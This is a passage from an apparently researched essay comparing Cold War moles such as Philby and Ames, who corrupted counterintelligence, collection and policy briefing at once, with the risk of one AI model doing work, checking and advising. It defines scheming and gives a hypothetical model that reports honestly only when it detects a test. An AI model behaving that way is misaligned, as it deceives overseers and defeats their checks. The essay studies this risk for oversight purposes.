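# Trusted insiders who compromised several intelligence functions at once, and what they suggest about relying on one trusted AI

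## Intelligence work, trusted insiders and the comparison with AI

An intelligence service gathers information that other governments and armed groups try to hide, works out what it means, and reports to its own government. The United States has eighteen such organisations. The two most relevant here are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits spies abroad and writes analysis for the president, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), a police force that also hunts foreign spies inside the country. Britain divides the work similarly between MI6, which operates abroad, and MI5, which handles security at home. For most of the Cold War, their main opponent was the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service.

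Every intelligence service has to trust people with its secrets, and occasionally one of them works for the other side. People usually measure the damage in stolen documents and dead agents. In a few cases the damage went further, because one person or source corrupted several parts of the system at once, including the parts meant to detect it. To understand how that can happen, one has to know what the parts are and how each should catch the others' mistakes.

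### One report, from a source to the president

Suppose an engineer at a foreign missile plant agrees to talk to a CIA officer. His information would follow the standard route.

Policymakers have already told the agencies what they want to know about, including missiles. At a meeting, the engineer says that the plant has begun building a longer-range model, and the officer reports this to headquarters. This is *collection*. Agencies also collect information from satellites, intercepted messages and newspapers. In *How The IC Works*, the U.S. Intelligence Community calls information at this stage raw intelligence because nobody has yet examined it thoroughly.

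Someone now has to check the engineer himself. This is *source validation*, which means checking who a source is, how he could know what he reports, and whether someone else directs him. *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (Butler, 2004), the report of a British inquiry, lists the questions. Has everyone along the reporting chain quoted the informant accurately? Does he have access to the facts he claims to know, and enough knowledge to understand them? Is he making it up? Does he want money, or want to please? Could an opponent control him, or be feeding him information? The answers can change, so the questions have to be asked again. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (Reagan, 2014), a glossary for American military staff, quotes a Defense Department handbook, according to which validation lasts as long as the relationship does and secret foreign sources need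 periodic rechecking.

The officer who recruited the engineer has a stake in his being genuine, which is a good reason to have someone else judge him too. That is one of the jobs of *counterintelligence*, the work of detecting and defeating hostile spies and checking that one's own sources are genuine. Counterintelligence officers worry that a foreign service may have sent the engineer, or that someone inside the CIA might betray him. Their work runs alongside all six steps in the U.S. Intelligence Community's official account of what it does (planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation), though it is not listed as one of them. To do it properly, they need to see files on both sources and staff, so they learn many of the secrets they protect.

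Different people then carry out the *analysis*. An analyst who has probably never met the engineer compares his claim with satellite pictures of the plant, intercepted messages and reports from other sources, then writes a judgement about what the foreign government is building and why. Butler distinguished validation, which checks whether the process that produced a report can be trusted, from analysis, which then examines the facts in the report in their own right.

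The last function is *informing policymakers*. If the missile is important enough, it may reach the President's Daily Brief, which the U.S. Intelligence Community describes as a daily summary of information and analysis for the president and senior advisers, presented in some form since 1946. By then the engineer's report has been cut to a sentence or two. The WMD Commission, in its *Case Study* of the failure over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, found that the Brief's short articles left little room for doubt or nuance, and that their headlines left none. It also found that a series of articles on one subject looks like mounting confirmation even when every article rests on the same source. If the president reads about the missile on four mornings, all four articles may rest on what the one engineer said.

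### How the functions check one another

The CIA, in *The intelligence cycle*, describes this route as “a system of checks and balances”. Counterintelligence should catch a false source before collectors rely on him. Analysts also test the source, and can send the question back if satellite pictures show no new construction at the plant. When a new report contradicts the settled view, analysts should reconsider that view. Analysts and collectors can also alert counterintelligence, for instance when several good sources fall silent within a few months. Those who brief the president should pass on the doubts along with the conclusions, and everyone should recheck the evidence when the president asks questions. Counterintelligence also watches the staff of every function, including its own.

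In practice the checks are not so separate. Butler observed that validation often judges a source's reliability partly by whether his information is coherent and consistent. That is sensible, but it can become circular. A source who tells analysts what they already believe can look reliable for that reason, and his reports then strengthen the belief. Distrusting every claim that rests on one person would discard too much intelligence. Butler rejected the idea that single-source intelligence is always suspect, and a government's best-kept secrets may be known to only one person willing to talk.

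A check can also catch a problem but have no effect because the result never reaches the people who need it. The WMD Commission found that the main American estimate of October 2002 included information on Iraq from a source officials already knew to be a fabricator, someone who invents or inflates information, usually for gain. The agencies had no uniform rule for recalling a bad source's reports, so analysts went on using them.

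### Insiders, moles and controlled sources

An *insider* is someone or something that has authorised access and can misuse it without breaking in. The term covers careless clerks as well as traitors. A *mole* is an insider who secretly works for a hostile service over a long period.

A *controlled source* is someone outside an intelligence service who appears to report to it while its opponent directs him. American military usage is broader, and the entry for the term in Reagan's glossary would cover any agent who takes tasks from an intelligence organisation. The glossary's "double agent" is closer to the meaning here. The controlled source hands over *feed material*, information from the opponent that is often partly true. The FBI definition in Reagan's glossary describes it as usually true but unimportant, since its purpose is to maintain the source's apparent value to the service receiving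 it. A record of accurate reports is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

In the 1980s the KGB sent Aleksandr Zhomov to the CIA as a false volunteer. In *Beautiful in Another Context*, Orleans (2025) describes the operation as part of a wider disinformation campaign to hide the identity of Aldrich Ames, the KGB's agent inside the CIA. Orleans argues that the case shows how a well-tailored operation can manipulate the target's attempts to validate a source.

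Most accounts of espionage are about theft. An insider copies documents or names agents for an opponent. This harms the service, but its own picture of the world may still be right. Other insiders also shape what the institution believes. They can vouch for a bad source, discourage an investigation, or decide which report deserves attention. Graves (2026) argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that the most dangerous insider is sometimes the one colleagues trust to help interpret information, even if others steal more of it.

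A mole can change what analysts believe by stealing secrets, without writing any analysis himself. Suppose he tells the opponent about the missile engineer. The opponent can arrest the engineer, and the analysts lose their best source on the plant. Or it can leave him in place and force him to pass on feed material, which gives them a false picture of the plant. If the mole can also see how headquarters receives the reports, the opponent can correct whatever arouses suspicion. And if the mole works in counterintelligence, he may be one of the people colleagues consult about the engineer. One betrayal has then affected collection, analysis, the president's brief and the office that should have raised the alarm.

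Engineers call this pattern a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing. A hospital with two excellent emergency pumps can lose both at once if they run off one generator, and testing the pumps one at a time would not reveal the problem. In an intelligence system, the shared dependency can be a person, or a source whom everybody believes.

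It also makes the cleanup harder. After a betrayal, a service carries out a *damage assessment*, an inquiry into what it lost and which past reports and decisions it can no longer trust. A list of stolen papers covers only the losses, so the service must also reopen judgements that other people have since built on, perhaps for years.

### Four cases

In the 1930s, Soviet intelligence recruited the Cambridge Five, British men who had studied at Cambridge and went on to work in Britain's intelligence services and Foreign Office. The most important here is Kim Philby. Graves recounts that Philby rose to head MI6's anti-Soviet counterintelligence section and later became MI6's chief liaison with American intelligence in Washington.

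Aldrich Ames was a CIA officer working on counterintelligence against the Soviet Union when he began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985. He passed lie-detector tests while spending far more than his known income, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

Robert Hanssen spied intermittently for Moscow over more than two decades while he worked for the FBI, partly in counterintelligence. The FBI identified him through evidence it obtained from a Russian source, not through routine monitoring.

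The source code-named Curveball was an outsider who lied, not an officer who betrayed his service. He was an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, and he supplied virtually all the American intelligence on mobile biological weapons plants that Iraq turned out not to have.

The WMD Commission classed Curveball as a fabricator. He was neither an insider nor a mole, but he belongs in the set because several functions failed around him. The Commission blamed collectors who did not vet him, analysts who relied on him because his claims fitted what they already thought, and intelligence leaders who did not tell policymakers about his flaws. His case suggests that this kind of failure can happen without a traitor on the inside. It also makes the set less uniform, so a lesson drawn from Philby may not apply to a man who never held a security clearance.

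### The comparison with AI

An AI model here means a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and other data to write, answer questions and carry out tasks. An organisation can run many copies of one model at once and give each a different job.

A *misaligned AI* pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment similarly, as a gap between what a model's makers or users wanted and the model's goals, and hence its behaviour. For example, if a model's makers wanted accurate summaries but its training rewarded summaries that readers liked, it might learn to leave out bad news. An AI system is *scheming* when it hides its aims from those overseeing it in order to pursue them. The same model would be scheming if it included bad news whenever it detected a test and left it out again afterwards.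 A model can be misaligned without scheming, in which case its unintended aim may be easy to see.

Graves would use counterintelligence only when a system has trusted access, some discretion, and influence over what the institution sees or believes, and its workings are hard to inspect. Many other faults don't require it. A model that invents a fact has an accuracy problem, as Graves points out, and a model that an outsider breaks into has a cybersecurity problem.

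Intelligence agencies are moving towards that position. Graves reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency would have AI co-workers in its analytic platforms within a couple of years. They would help to draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's professional standards. In the remarks Graves quotes, Ellis does not say whether one model would do both, but any organisation could easily give both tasks to one model and then ask it whether to rely on the result.

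The main question in the comparison is whether a fault in one AI model can defeat the work, the checking and the advice when that model does all three. The work corresponds roughly to collection and analysis, the checking to counterintelligence, and the advice to informing policymakers. Philby's career is the most extreme human example, since his posts let him see what his service knew, whom it suspected and what its allies thought.

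The comparison between insiders and AI does not require the AI to have human motives. Reagan's glossary lists the standard motives for betraying one's country as money, ideology, coercion and ego. Graves accepts that none of these moves an AI model, and bases the comparison on the model's position inside the institution. The usual American definition of insider risk does not require malice either, since, as Pistillo and colleagues note, it covers harm that an insider does “wittingly or unwittingly”. Most of the official rules assume that the insider is a person, but one federal definition from 2010, which Reagan reproduces, uses the phrase “an entity with authorized access”.

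Intent still affects how a failure unfolds. A mole watches the investigators and changes his habits when they come close, and a scheming AI might do something similar. An ordinary blind spot does not react to anyone, but it can be present in the copy of the model that writes the draft, the copy that reviews it and the copy that tells a manager it is sound.

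## Kim Philby and the Cambridge Five inside British intelligence

For a long time, most of what outsiders knew about the Cambridge Five came from defectors, journalists and the memoir Kim Philby wrote in Moscow. In January 2025, MI5 released more than 100 files, including 21 on Philby and 22 each on Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. Dunton's *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* describes transcripts of interrogations and bugged telephone calls, and the record of Philby's partial confession in 1963.

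The files leave gaps. An independent researcher's post, Coldspur's *Special Bulletin*, argues that MI5 has still not released its most important early file on Philby. The spies' own statements may also be incomplete, because each man who confessed decided how much to admit.

### Where the five worked

Dunton considers the usual term "spy ring" misleading because the five men worked largely independently. Markson (2025), in *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years*, reports from the file that Cairncross told MI5 in 1964 he had met Donald Maclean at the Foreign Office and Philby at MI6 without suspecting either of them. Together, the five still reached most of the system.

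Harold Macmillan, then foreign secretary, described the careers of Maclean and Guy Burgess in a speech to Parliament (Hansard, 1955). Hale's *Espionage, Double-Dealing and Mystery* traces Philby's career, and ABC News' *Queen Elizabeth II wasn't told about Soviet spy in her palace* covers Blunt's. The Critic's *Infamous five* (2026), a review of Antonia Senior's history *Stalin's Apostles*, summarises what the spies gave away.

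| Spy | Post | Function | What he could pass to Moscow | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philby | Head of MI6's anti-Soviet section, by 1945 | Counterintelligence | What MI6 knew about Soviet spies, and who was offering to reveal more | Hale |
| Philby | MI6 station chief in Turkey, 1947–49 | Collection | Plans for operations in the Soviet Union and the Balkans | Hale |
| Philby | MI6 chief in Washington, 1949–51 | Liaison, which touched every function | American secrets as well as British ones | Hale |
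| Maclean | British embassy in Washington, until 1948 | Informing policymakers, as a recipient | Early plans for NATO | The Critic |
| Maclean | Head of the Foreign Office's American Department, from 1950 | Informing policymakers, as a recipient | Latin American affairs and some American business | Hansard |
| Burgess | Foreign Office press officer from 1944, then assistant to a minister from 1946 | Informing policymakers, as a recipient | Papers that reached the minister's office | Hansard |
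| Burgess | Far Eastern Department, then the Washington embassy, 1950–51 | Informing policymakers, as a recipient | Diplomatic papers | Hansard |
| Blunt | MI5 officer in the Second World War | Counterintelligence | Secret MI5 information | ABC News |
| Cairncross | Private secretary to the minister Lord Hankey, 1940–42 | Informing policymakers | Cabinet papers | Markson |
| Cairncross | Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre, until 1943 | Collection | The contents of decrypted German messages | Markson |
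| Cairncross | Section V of MI6, from 1943 | Counterintelligence | Summaries of his work | Markson |

The five affected analysis indirectly, since none of these posts was an analyst's. They helped Moscow hide things, and Philby also explained events to his superiors.

The material the five handed over included nearly all the wartime Cabinet minutes, the first feasibility study of an atomic weapon in 1941, and much of Britain's planning for a possible war with the Soviet Union, according to Senior, as reported in The Critic. All five could take secret papers home, supposedly to work on them. Maclean was so close to the secret talks about NATO in March 1948 that Senior thinks Moscow probably knew more about them than the Foreign Office did. Macmillan, whose government had an obvious interest in making the loss look small, stressed to Parliament that Maclean's final department dealt largely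 with routine American matters.

Accounts of the same theft can differ. Cairncross said that he gave his controller summaries of the Bletchley decrypts and never copies. In Senior's version, Cairncross stuffed discarded decrypts down his trousers and handed them over at the railway station. The MI5 officer who took his confession thought he was “not a good liar” and so had no doubt that he was telling the whole truth.

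Burgess's indiscretion seems to have helped him. In late 1949, while on leave abroad, he talked so carelessly about intelligence matters that a disciplinary board severely reprimanded him. The Foreign Office then sent him to Washington for a trial on routine work. Even in 1955, four years after Burgess had fled to the Soviet Union, Macmillan told Parliament that indiscretion was not generally a characteristic of secret agents.

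### Philby's rise

Arnold Deutsch, a Soviet intelligence officer, recruited Philby in 1934, according to the catalogue of The National Archives. Philby then built a more conservative reputation by joining the Anglo-German Fellowship and reporting on the Spanish Civil War for *The Times*. MI5 had noted in 1933 that he belonged to the Cambridge University Socialist Society. According to Coldspur, the released files show that MI6 asked MI5 about him in 1939 and again in June 1940. MI6 still hired him that year.

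Philby, a Soviet agent, worked first on clandestine attacks and counter-espionage. By the end of the war he was running Section 9, which handled operations against the Soviet Union and was supposed to prevent Soviet espionage. If a defector or a foreign service gave MI6 a lead about Soviet agents in Britain, there was a good chance it would come to him. He could then warn Moscow and influence what MI6 did next.

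In February 1947 Philby moved to Istanbul, a base for spying on the Soviet Union and the communist Balkans. He saw less there of what London suspected, but he ran the operations himself. He also had access to Soviet defectors, and in 1948 he interviewed Ismail Akhmedov, a military intelligence officer who had fled to Turkey six years earlier. Hale notes that the long interviews had no apparent effect.

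Philby's most valuable posting was in Washington, which began in September 1949. He dealt with both the CIA and the FBI, so he could learn what both the Americans and the British suspected. His main contact at the CIA was James Angleton, whom he had known in wartime London and whose job included dealing with friendly foreign services. The two men lunched regularly, and their families spent Thanksgiving together. Phillip Knightley, who interviewed Philby in Moscow in 1988, writes in the London Review of Books that Angleton introduced Philby to colleagues and vouched for him. Because they had Angleton's word, those colleagues had less reason to judge Philby for themselves.

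### The Volkov affair

In the late summer of 1945 a Soviet officer offered to expose Philby, and MI6 gave Philby the case.

Konstantin Volkov was officially the Soviet vice-consul in Istanbul, but he was in fact deputy chief of Soviet intelligence in Turkey. On 27 August he wrote to his British counterpart, Page, asking for a meeting. Page lost the letter and forgot about it. Volkov came in person with his wife on 4 September, and nine days later he brought written terms, asking for £50,000 and asylum in Britain for them both.

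In return, Volkov offered to name Soviet agents. Hale puts the number at 314 in Turkey and 250 in Britain, including two Foreign Office diplomats and the “head of a section of the British counter-espionage in London”. The Independent's *Last secrets of notorious spy Kim Philby revealed*, which draws on the 2025 files, puts it at nine within the British establishment, seven in the Foreign Office and two in MI6. The numbers differ, but in both accounts Volkov could have led investigators to Philby.

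Volkov also warned that Moscow could read British diplomatic codes, and he insisted that nothing about him go to London by telegram. The consulate therefore sent its report by diplomatic bag, though it kept using the same codes for everything else. Hale says the report reached London on 9 September, which cannot be right if Volkov delivered his terms on the 13th, but 19 September would fit. Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, handed the report to Philby.

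Giving Philby the Volkov case seemed sensible, because Volkov was a Soviet intelligence officer who wanted to defect and Philby ran the section that dealt with Soviet intelligence. Hale finds the decision hard to explain, because Volkov had described Philby fairly clearly. That may have been less clear at the time, when the description could have fitted other section heads. But a rule that kept the report away from everyone it might describe would have kept it from Philby, even if nobody suspected him in particular.

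Philby later wrote that he "stared at the papers rather longer than necessary" while he collected his thoughts. Soviet sources have since revealed that he had an urgent meeting with his controller, Boris Krotov, soon after the report arrived. He then persuaded Menzies to let him go to Istanbul and deal with Volkov himself. After further delays, he arrived between 26 and 28 September. On 1 and 2 October, he and Page tried to reach Volkov by telephoning the Soviet consulate.

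By then, or very soon afterwards, Soviet officers had drugged the Volkovs and carried them on stretchers to an aircraft bound for Moscow, where they were tortured and killed. Historians disagree about the date of the abduction. Hale cites one account that puts it a few hours before the second telephone call and another that puts it two days before Philby landed. If the earlier date is right, his warning from London and his delay in leaving had been enough, and nothing he did in Istanbul made any difference.

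MI6 then needed to know what had gone wrong, and Philby wrote the explanation. He reported of Volkov, “Either he, or his wife, or both, made some fatal mistake.” His version was easier to believe because there was real evidence for an innocent explanation. A member of the consulate admitted mentioning Volkov's name on a telephone call to the embassy in Ankara, and the British assumed that the Soviets were listening. In his memoir, Philby says the theory that someone had tipped off the Russians had no solid evidence behind it and was not worth including in his report.

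Menzies accepted that Volkov had probably changed his mind. Philby had received the warning, controlled the response and written the account of why it failed. Graves fears that an AI could have this kind of influence.

Others besides Philby contributed to the failure. Page's forgetfulness delayed the case by eight days. The British ambassador in Ankara disliked having spies in his embassy, and MI6's station chief in Istanbul, Cyril Machray, heard nothing until Philby arrived. Hale believes that Machray, if told earlier, would almost certainly have moved the couple quickly to a safe house. An honest officer in Philby's position might therefore have lost Volkov too, but would have had every reason to look for the person who had betrayed Volkov.

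The 2025 files add Philby's own admission. In Beirut in January 1963, his friend Nicholas Elliott, an MI6 officer, secretly recorded their conversation. Elliott supposed that Philby had mainly given the Russians information of direct interest to them, "like the Volkov business". "Indeed," Philby replied, and changed the subject. This is good evidence that he warned Moscow, though he did not say when or how. *Kim Philby owned up to spying for Russia* (Cordon, 2025) notes that in the same conversation he falsely claimed to have broken off contact with Soviet intelligence in 1946. Volkov had disappeared in 1945, within the period Philby was already admitting to, so the admission did him little further harm.

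### The operations in Albania

Between 1947 and 1951, by Hale's dates, Britain and the United States sent guerrilla fighters into Albania to bring down its communist government. Albanian security forces caught and killed nearly all of them. Philby later admitted a role in betraying the operations and said he had no regrets.

Sources disagree about how much difference Philby made. Aspects of History's *Stalin's Apostles*, another review of Senior's book, makes the strongest claim, that as head of the anti-Soviet section he personally ensured that hundreds of anti-communist guerrillas parachuted into the hands of torturers and executioners. The dates contradict this for Albania, at least. Philby had moved to Istanbul by February 1947 and was there or in Washington during the landings, so he could still have betrayed them, but not as head of the section. According to The Critic, Philby's betrayal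 doomed such operations from the start, but they would very probably have achieved little in any circumstances.

Those two judgements can both be true, and a smaller operation from Philby's time in Turkey shows why it is hard to divide the blame. In 1948 or early 1949, MI6 sent two young émigrés into Soviet Georgia, armed and carrying gold coins. They had grown up in France and, as Philby put it, knew Georgia only by hearsay. The Turkish security service reported a burst of gunfire minutes after they crossed. One man fell, and the other walked off through a wood and nobody heard from him again. Hale finds no clear evidence that Philby betrayed them, but considers it extremely likely. But they had crossed dangerously close to a Soviet garrison town, and border guards might have shot them without Philby's help.

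Measuring his contribution properly would require comparing these missions with similar ones he knew nothing about. The poor planning also made his treachery harder to see, because commanders could blame it when men disappeared, much as MI6 could blame a careless telephone call for the loss of Volkov.

### Moscow's doubts about its own agents

The five sent Moscow so much material that its analysts had trouble reading it all, according to Senior's account in Publishers Weekly's *Stalin's Apostles*. During the war, some Soviet officers wondered whether it was too good to be true. Britain had apparently let men with communist pasts into its most secret offices, and the officers thought the British might be controlling them. Elena Modrzhinskaya, a Soviet counterintelligence officer, led a group that suspected Philby of working for Britain.

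The suspicion was wrong, but raising it was a normal part of validating sources. Another belief probably made it worse. Quillette's *Treacherous Men* (2026) reports that Moscow, wrongly believing that Philby's father worked for British intelligence, had ordered Philby to spy on him. Stalin's purges also left few people in Moscow who could vouch for the five from personal knowledge, because by 1939 the officers who had recruited and trained them were dead, in prison, missing or on the run.

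Moscow's doubts about its British sources limited what it did with their material but did not stop it from acting. Cairncross's controller was enthusiastic about his reports from Bletchley Park, which revealed German intentions on the Eastern Front, and paid him £100 for information about a German attack. The Russians showed little interest in his later work at MI6, though perhaps more because of wartime priorities than mistrust. Moscow also acted quickly on Philby's warning about Volkov, one of its own officers. It could check the warning by watching him, which was much easier than testing a stolen Cabinet paper.

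A few writers have suggested that Modrzhinskaya was right and Philby was working for Britain all along. A 1968 biography claimed that his superiors knew about his Soviet contacts and allowed him to play a double game. Hale rejects this because the book gives no source. If he had been working for Britain, MI6 would presumably have used him to send feed material to Moscow, and it would have protected him in 1963 instead of letting him flee.

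### From the decrypted cables to Beirut

The evidence that began to expose the group came from outside the offices where its members worked. American codebreakers had learned to read parts of wartime Soviet intelligence cables, in a project later known as Venona. Some of the cables drew on a source code-named HOMER, who had access to the British embassy in Washington. The codebreaking was still secret when Macmillan described the inquiry to Parliament in 1955, so he said only that in January 1949 a report had arrived that British information had reached the Soviet authorities a few years earlier.

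At first, many people could have been HOMER. Investigators did not settle on Maclean until April 1951, and Philby could follow their progress for part of that time. According to Coldspur's *Kim Philby in 1951*, MI5 later acknowledged that he had known about the progress of the case since early January. MI5 never considered that he might be telling a Soviet controller in the United States.

Burgess, who had been lodging with Philby in Washington, carried the warning to Britain. The Foreign Office had recalled him after the ambassador complained about his work and behaviour. Blunt met him when he landed on 7 May, and Burgess saw Maclean two days later. Blunt was also keeping the KGB's man in London informed. Burgess and Maclean fled on 25 May.

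Coldspur argues that Maclean did not need a last-minute warning that his interrogation was about to begin, though many histories say someone must have given him one. The day before the flight, officials had postponed the interrogation until 18 June. Soviet officers had been planning the escape for at least a week, and Maclean had already noticed that people were following him and keeping papers from him. This reconstruction relies partly on the memoir of Yuri Modin, the KGB officer concerned, but it fits the British dates. If it is correct, MI5 spent months asking who had leaked the timing of the interrogation, when the important leak had come much earlier.

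Philby had not expected Burgess to go too, and their friendship now put him under suspicion. He tried to direct the inquiry towards Burgess. According to The Independent's *Kim Philby*, he cabled Menzies that he had pieced together suspicious facts about his former lodger, including a camera and a sunlamp that could be used to develop film. He added that Burgess had made frequent trips to New York, presumably to meet a Soviet handler. He did not mention that Burgess had been carrying messages to Philby's own contact.

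Dick White, the head of counter-espionage at MI5, questioned Philby in June 1951. In Coldspur's harsh but detailed reading, the transcripts show White talking too much, suggesting answers and failing to master his brief, while telephones rang in the background. MI6 was divided between caution and loyalty. The CIA's director made it known that Philby was no longer welcome in Washington, and Menzies told Philby he would have to resign. In July, however, a senior MI6 officer assured the Americans that Philby was guilty of nothing worse than indiscretion. Angleton wrote a four-page memorandum defending Philby.

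In December Helenus Milmo, a barrister, interrogated Philby far more effectively. The transcript runs to 89 pages, and Dunton notes that Philby often had no answer. Milmo concluded that Philby was guilty, but MI5 could not act without a confession. MI6 began to contest the findings. Jim Skardon, who had obtained a confession from the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, tried next and found Philby "more of an enigma than ever".

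Volkov's warning was still on file, and American officials had pressed Britain that summer to question Philby about it. In October the CIA's director said he understood MI5 now believed Philby was the man Volkov had described. Guy Liddell, MI5's deputy head, wrote in his diary that this was far from the case.

The suspicion became public on 25 October 1955, when the MP Marcus Lipton used parliamentary privilege to ask about Philby's “dubious third man activities”. Macmillan replied for the government on 7 November that he had no reason to conclude that Philby had betrayed his country or was the “third man”, adding, as Time quotes him, “if indeed there was one”. Philby then held a press conference and denied everything. He later said that the authorities could not charge him and did not want to clear him. The government lacked usable proof, but its statement sounded like a finding of innocence.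 In 1956 Philby went to Beirut as a newspaper correspondent, and he resumed some work for MI6.

The decisive witness against Philby was Flora Solomon, a family friend. He had told her in the 1930s that he was helping the Soviet side. She kept this to herself until 1962, when she told a former MI5 officer, as The Week's *Kim Philby* recounts. Her evidence did not depend on the offices where Philby had worked, and he had no way to intercept it.

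MI6 sent Elliott to confront Philby, although some in MI5 objected that Elliott would be too soft on an old friend. Philby admitted to warning Maclean, whom he said he had recruited, and handed over a typed statement about his work for the Russians up to 1940. He protected Blunt, saying he thought Blunt would never have worked for the Russians. On 23 January 1963 Philby disappeared from Beirut, and he later surfaced in Moscow. It remains unsettled whether Elliott let him go on purpose.

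Blunt and Cairncross both confessed in 1964, and neither faced prosecution. The officer who questioned Blunt suspected that he was still holding something back.

In Washington, Angleton, by then the CIA's head of counterintelligence, was responsible for working out what Philby had learned. The rules had required him to record each official meeting with Philby between 1949 and 1951, but according to Knightley in the London Review of Books, he burned the records. CIA officers who read his 30-page damage assessment found it uninformative and thought it was meant to divert attention from Philby. Angleton, who had long trusted Philby, then spent years looking for moles inside the CIA.

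## How Aldrich Ames's betrayal reached analysts and presidents

Angleton's search for moles damaged the CIA twice. While it lasted, he treated Soviet volunteers as probable plants, which paralysed operations against the Soviet bloc. In the mid-1970s the agency reacted against his suspicion. Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence chief whom Orleans quotes, said this reaction destroyed counterintelligence at the agency, so that spies went undetected and sources under enemy control flourished. Aldrich Ames was one of those spies, and he helped the KGB plant some of those sources. Official inquiries later traced the consequences as far as the White House, so more is known about how his betrayal affected decisions than in Philby's case.

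### A counterintelligence chief who met Soviet officials

In September 1983 Ames became chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), he regularly reviewed whether the CIA's Soviet sources were genuine and whether the other side had discovered any of them. The job gave him access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. In the Los Angeles Times' *For CIA, One of Its Worst Nightmares*, the former CIA official George Carver said that Philby had held the same job when he ran Section 9. Ames was much more junior than Philby, but the job still let him read the files.

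In March 1984 Ames also began part-time work for a CIA field office that looked for recruits among Soviet officials in Washington. His supervisor and the FBI approved. He knew the names of the CIA's Soviet sources, and the new work gave him an official reason to have lunch with Soviet diplomats. Senior managers in his own division, which ran operations against the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, later said they had not known about the meetings and would have stopped them.

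The CIA had another chance to move Ames when he announced that he intended to marry a Colombian citizen. Counterintelligence staff recommended transferring him to a less sensitive post, and the head of the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies, agreed. The Committee found no record that anyone acted on the recommendation.

### April to June 1985

Ames was in debt and going through a divorce, and he said he first planned a single swindle. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer. In a note, he described two or three Soviets who had offered their services to the CIA, and asked for $50,000. The CIA already believed the KGB controlled these men, so Ames considered the information worthless. To prove he was a real CIA officer, he enclosed a page from an internal directory with his name highlighted.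 A KGB officer accepted the terms on 15 May. Two days later Ames collected the cash from Sergey Chuvakhin, the Soviet diplomat he was supposedly assessing as a recruit.

Ames later told the KGB that the CIA had seen through some of its false volunteers. This information was worth more than he thought because, as Orleans points out, knowing which ones had failed would help the KGB design better ones.

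On 13 June, without any request from the KGB, he gave Chuvakhin between five and seven pounds of documents carried out of headquarters in plastic bags. The documents identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources reporting on the Soviet Union. CIA officials testified that they knew of no larger delivery of secrets to the KGB at a single meeting. In the Committee's account, the KGB did not promise the $2 million until October at the earliest, though Orleans describes the delivery as a sale for that sum.

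Ames had trouble explaining why he went so far. He told the Committee's chairman that from mid-May to mid-June it was as if he had been sleepwalking, though he knew he could now have as much money as he wanted. He admitted that his motives were also calculated. A KGB officer secretly working for the Americans might learn that the KGB had an agent in the CIA and report it. By naming such officers, Ames removed the people best placed to expose him.

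He gave this explanation after he had been arrested and had agreed to cooperate, and it may be tidier than his thinking at the time. But the danger was real. Within two months a KGB officer had told the CIA about a different traitor.

### The losses that Edward Lee Howard could not explain

That officer was Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who defected on 1 August 1985. He had seen cables about a former CIA employee code-named "Robert", whom the CIA identified as Edward Lee Howard. The agency had hired Howard in 1981 and briefed him on its Moscow operations to prepare him for a posting there. It dismissed him in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a lie-detector test. Investigators believe he met the KGB in January 1985 and again in May. He escaped FBI surveillance on 21 September and fled to the Soviet Union.

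The CIA chose Ames as one of three officers to question Yurchenko. Ames questioned him 20 times in August and September, sometimes alone, and told the KGB everything he said. Nothing suggests that Yurchenko knew Ames was spying for the KGB, but if he had, he might have told Ames first.

Howard had betrayed operations, which made it harder to see that someone else was betraying them too. In at least one case the two men's disclosures overlapped. On 13 June, the day Ames handed over his documents, the KGB broke up a meeting in the Soviet Union between a CIA officer and a source. The Committee presumed that Howard had already given this source away, though the source was also on Ames's list. Time's *Victims of Aldrich Ames* dates the arrest of Adolf Tolkachev, a defence researcher who spied for the CIA in Moscow, to the same day.

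By January 1986 the CIA had learned that the Soviets had arrested three of its most important sources, one in Moscow and two who had been posted to European countries. Howard had not known about any of them, so he could not have betrayed them. All three were later executed. The Soviets learned of more than 20 operations during this period, and Howard could plausibly have exposed fewer than half of them. The Committee called the result “a virtual collapse of the CIA's Soviet operations”.

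Time magazine reports ten executions and about three dozen agents lost in all, while a later CIA director said at least nine had died. One of the dead was Sergei Motorin, who had identified the KGB officers at the Washington embassy for the FBI. The Soviet court that tried him cited his purchase of a water bed as proof of Western decadence.

The KGB would normally have avoided arresting so many people at once, because doing so pointed to a mole. Ames's handlers told him they regretted the danger to him but said their political leaders had left them little choice. Even so, a senior CIA official who reviewed the lost cases in early 1986 concluded that problems specific to each case could explain its loss. The KGB set out to encourage such explanations.

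### The KGB's controlled sources

In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), John Deutch, who became CIA director that year, divided the damage into three kinds: the loss of the agents, the exposure of American methods, and the opportunity for Moscow to pass feed material through sources it controlled.

Ames gave the KGB much of what it needed to plant false sources. Risen's *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies* reported Deutch's disclosure that Ames had revealed how the CIA validated its agents and had gone to extraordinary lengths to learn about its double-agent operations. Ames also handed over finished intelligence reports. The KGB could use the validation methods to work out which tests a false source would have to pass, and the reports to see what American analysts already believed.

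The Michigan Daily (1995) reported that the KGB forced some of the agents Ames had betrayed to send disinformation to the CIA. Cornwell (1995) wrote in *Bogus reports to White House heap new shame on CIA* that the KGB also installed its own agents to replace those lost. The once-genuine sources were especially hard to detect because the CIA had checked them years before and their early reports had been true.

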